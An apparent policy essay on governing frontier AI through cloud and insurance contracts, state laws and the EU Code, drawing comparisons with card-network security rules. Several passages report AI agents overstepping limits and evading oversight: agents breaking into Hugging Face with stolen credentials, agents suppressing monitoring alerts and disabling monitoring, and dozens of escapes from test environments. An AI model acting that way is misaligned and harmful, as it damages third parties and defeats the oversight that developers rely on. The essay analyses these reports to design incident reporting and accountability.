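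A developer could require its cloud company to protect the model weights it stores, and the cloud company could in turn require the developer to control its passwords. An insurer could ask both for proof that they had done so. A developer with other suppliers could move its weights away from a careless cloud company without shutting down its business.

The checklist would still protect weights less well than it protects card numbers. Nobody can cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. A thief who uses them privately may also leave no sign comparable to a fraudulent payment, so the developer might never learn which precaution had failed. The outside attackers that the Code describes in most detail are about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer that can stop them may not be able to stop a foreign intelligence service.

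A contract could also close a gap in the state laws. California, New York and Illinois all treat the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which is too late for an early warning. SB 53's separate whistleblower rules also cover theft that leads to property damage, but an insurer could require developers to report every theft.

### Audits and models that never go on sale

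Customers and insurers outside Illinois could use the audits that its law will require, since developers must publish a redacted copy. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules are stricter than those for PCI assessors, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Large customers could improve on the law by agreeing to accept an audit only if someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

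The audit is also narrow. It checks only whether the developer meets the law's requirements and follows its own framework, so a developer that follows a weak framework can pass. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that qualified auditors will be scarce, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI specialists may lack audit experience or independence. A customer that rejected a developer's auditor might therefore have no better one to suggest.

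Control of models used only inside a company is the hardest requirement to enforce by contract, because no buyer can insist on it. An internal model can still cause harm. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, points to OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

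A cloud company could see that the developer was using many chips but not what its agents were doing. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that didn't give it the same access METR has at Anthropic. That would have some effect on a developer that needed insurance, but the largest developers already carry much of their own risk. The state laws do better here because they require a summary of any risk assessment every three months, even if nobody outside has bought the model. But the developer writes the summaries, and they are confidential.

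### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026 and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five of its customers' datasets.

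SB 53 may not have required a report of the break-in. Three of its four kinds of critical incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the break-in qualifies. The New York and Illinois definitions are nearly the same. The EU's Code fits the break-in better because it calls for a report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack.

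OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. A contract that required reports only when a developer's own customers were harmed would therefore not have required a report of an attack on another company.

### A clause for cloud contracts

A cloud company could use wording like this in its contracts with AI developers:

> The customer must report a serious incident to the cloud company and an independent incident office within 15 days after the customer, or anyone using the service through the customer, has good reason to believe that it happened. The customer must warn any outsider whose systems or data are at risk within 24 hours. A serious incident occurs when an AI model that the customer trains, tests or runs, on this service or elsewhere, enters a computer system without permission, escapes from a test environment or disables monitoring,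 or when anyone steals the model's weights. The customer must include these duties in every contract that lets someone else use the service to train, test or run a model. An outsider harmed by an incident may enforce them. If the customer reports late or not at all, the cloud company may suspend, for up to 30 days, the type of work that caused the incident, and the customer must keep paying. The customer or the outsider may ask a panel of three to review the decision, and the panel must rule within 14 days.

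Suppose a developer hires a testing firm, and on 1 June the firm's agents break into a university's computers. The firm notices on 8 June but does not tell the developer until 12 June.

**Flow-down.** The testing firm must accept the same duties, or the developer may never hear about the break-in. Yoo points out that standards help settle which company in a chain handles which task. Here the contract should name the company that files the report, because otherwise each may assume the other has done it. The chain fails if the developer leaves the clause out of its contract with the testing firm, as merchants sometimes did with their service providers. It also doesn't bind a company that runs its tests entirely in its own data centres.

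The 15-day reporting period starts on 8 June, so the report is due on 23 June. If it started only when the developer found out, the testing firm's silence would have given the developer four more days. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the Act also sets a 15-day limit for serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but shortens it to two days for widespread ones. Fifteen days allows time for a useful account of the causes but is far too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so the clause separately requires a warning within 24 hours, which fails if the developer cannot tell whose computers its agents entered.

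**Verification.** The cloud company may see unusual network traffic, but encryption can hide what the agents did. The incident office would learn more by comparing developers' reports with victims' complaints, though this comparison would miss break-ins that victims never notice or cannot trace to a developer. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An auditor could look for missing reports by checking a random sample of the developer's test logs.

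A developer also has a reason to stay silent about an incident. Suppose reporting it would cost $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and being suspended for hiding it would cost $20 million. A developer that cares only about money will report when the chance of being caught is above 25 percent.

If the developer rents 100,000 chips and uses 2,000 for this kind of test, the cloud company can sanction it by suspending only those 2,000. The cloud company still collects rent on them, and businesses that use the developer's finished models are unaffected. The sanction fails if the developer can move its tests to a supplier whose contract has no such clause, or if the cloud company fears losing the whole account when the contract ends. The developer could also argue, as Genesco did against Visa, that paying rent for suspended chips is an unlawful penalty.

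Drawing the appeal panel at random from a list of qualified people would keep either side from choosing a friendly panel. If the panel finds that the developer did report on time, the cloud company should refund the rent, but the developer will still have lost up to two weeks of testing. The university can also ask for a review if the cloud company does nothing. Its right to enforce the clause matters because courts have rejected banks' claims when a merchant's contract barred outsiders from suing. The university can't use that right if it doesn't know the clause exists, so the 24-hour warning should mention the clause.

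### Few companies, with shares in one another

The experts who drafted the Code assumed that its strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. A card network can drop one merchant among millions with little loss of revenue, but a cloud company might have two or three frontier developers as customers and own part of one of them. Punishing that developer would reduce both the cloud company's revenue and the value of its stake.

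Disclosure would help a little. New York will require large developers to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company, so officials could see when an enforcer had a stake. A better remedy is to have the incident office, rather than the owner, decide whether a report was late. The contract could then require the cloud company to carry out the suspension. Registrars do much the same when they transfer a domain name after a panel's decision. But ICANN can end the business of a registrar that refuses, and no equivalent body accredits cloud companies.

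### When companies refuse together

In the United States, a company can generally choose its customers, but if several competitors agree to refuse the same customer, a court may treat this as an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas burner alleged that a trade association had denied it a seal of approval after unfair tests that its competitors influenced. Gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. An AI developer could make a similar claim if cloud companies that sell their own models agreed to deny it chips.

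Good intentions are not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected that defence. The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), where a buying cooperative had expelled a member, but it treated such an expulsion as more suspect if the group has market power or controls something its rivals need to compete. The largest cloud companies might well fit that description.

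Antitrust law still leaves room for a common standard. An independent body could publish objective requirements, let developers and outsiders comment, and hear appeals. Each cloud company would need to decide alone whether to adopt the requirements, since retailers sued the card networks for imposing the same liability rule on the same day. Sharing incident reports is safer than sharing a blacklist, as long as the reports leave out prices and product plans. The surest protection for joint refusals would be a statute that permits them and puts a public authority in charge.

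### Models that anyone can download

If the best downloadable model is about three months behind the best closed ones, restrictions on a closed model would keep its abilities out of general reach for only about that long. Strict terms could also push some customers towards downloadable models with fewer safeguards.

The EU's Code already allows for this. It exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one is available to download. On the same assumption, a developer could stop applying those measures to a leading model about three months after release. The exemption is reasonable for a single model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it, but it makes protection depend on what other developers publish.

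Contracts would still reach many users of downloadable models, because running a large one takes expensive chips that most people rent. Cloud companies could apply the incident clause to these customers too, and sites that distribute models could refuse dangerous ones. Neither step would stop a group with its own hardware and a copy of the weights. Even a three-month delay may help if software companies use it to repair flaws that a new closed model has found, but it would be too short to prepare hospitals for an engineered disease.

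### What the law can do for outsiders

Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to enforce, but California could sue without one. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

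The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, which a private contract between two other companies could not do. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted one for every user OpenAI had misled.

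Little of this would clearly compensate Hugging Face, which would probably have to sue for damages itself. Cloud contracts could provide compensation faster by requiring developers to pay into a fund for outsiders. If five developers each spent $20 billion a year on computing and contributed 0.1 percent of that, the fund would receive $100 million a year, the value of the computing power that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for. The fund could cover damage from break-ins, but very little of a disaster that cost many billions.

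### Why card networks' experience does not carry over to catastrophes

Card networks can improve their rules by trial and error because they see many breaches. Suppose 10,000 merchants each have a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year. A new rule that halves the risk will cut breaches from about 200 to about 100, and the network will see the difference within a year. Suppose instead that ten frontier developers each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. A rule that halves that risk changes the expected rate from one catastrophe every ten years to one every twenty. Nobody could tell from a few years of records whether the rule had worked.

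A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If developers have gone n developer-years without a catastrophe, the highest yearly risk per developer that fits this record at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten developers with five clean years each have 50 clean years in total (n = 50), so each developer's yearly risk could still be as high as 5.8 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one of the ten causing a catastrophe in the sixth year is about 45 percent. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that. These figures also depend on the risk staying the same, although developers keep releasing more capable models.

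Banks can reverse most of the harm from a card breach by refunding customers and replacing their cards, so the card networks could let some merchants keep old terminals and pay for the resulting fraud. An AI developer cannot make up for thousands of deaths with a payment, and the first catastrophe might be too large for anyone to apply its lessons afterward.

Near misses offer more data. METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, to learn what motivated the behaviour and how training produced it (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). More than 80 incidents at one company could reveal patterns that a record with no catastrophes could not, which is a good reason for a contract to require reports of escapes that hurt nobody.

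Turning near misses into an estimate of catastrophic risk is much harder. Nobody knows how many escapes from test environments correspond to one disaster, and fixing their causes may not stop someone from using a model to design a weapon. Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, so a fall in reported incidents could mean either that agents are behaving better or that their developers are missing more of what they do.
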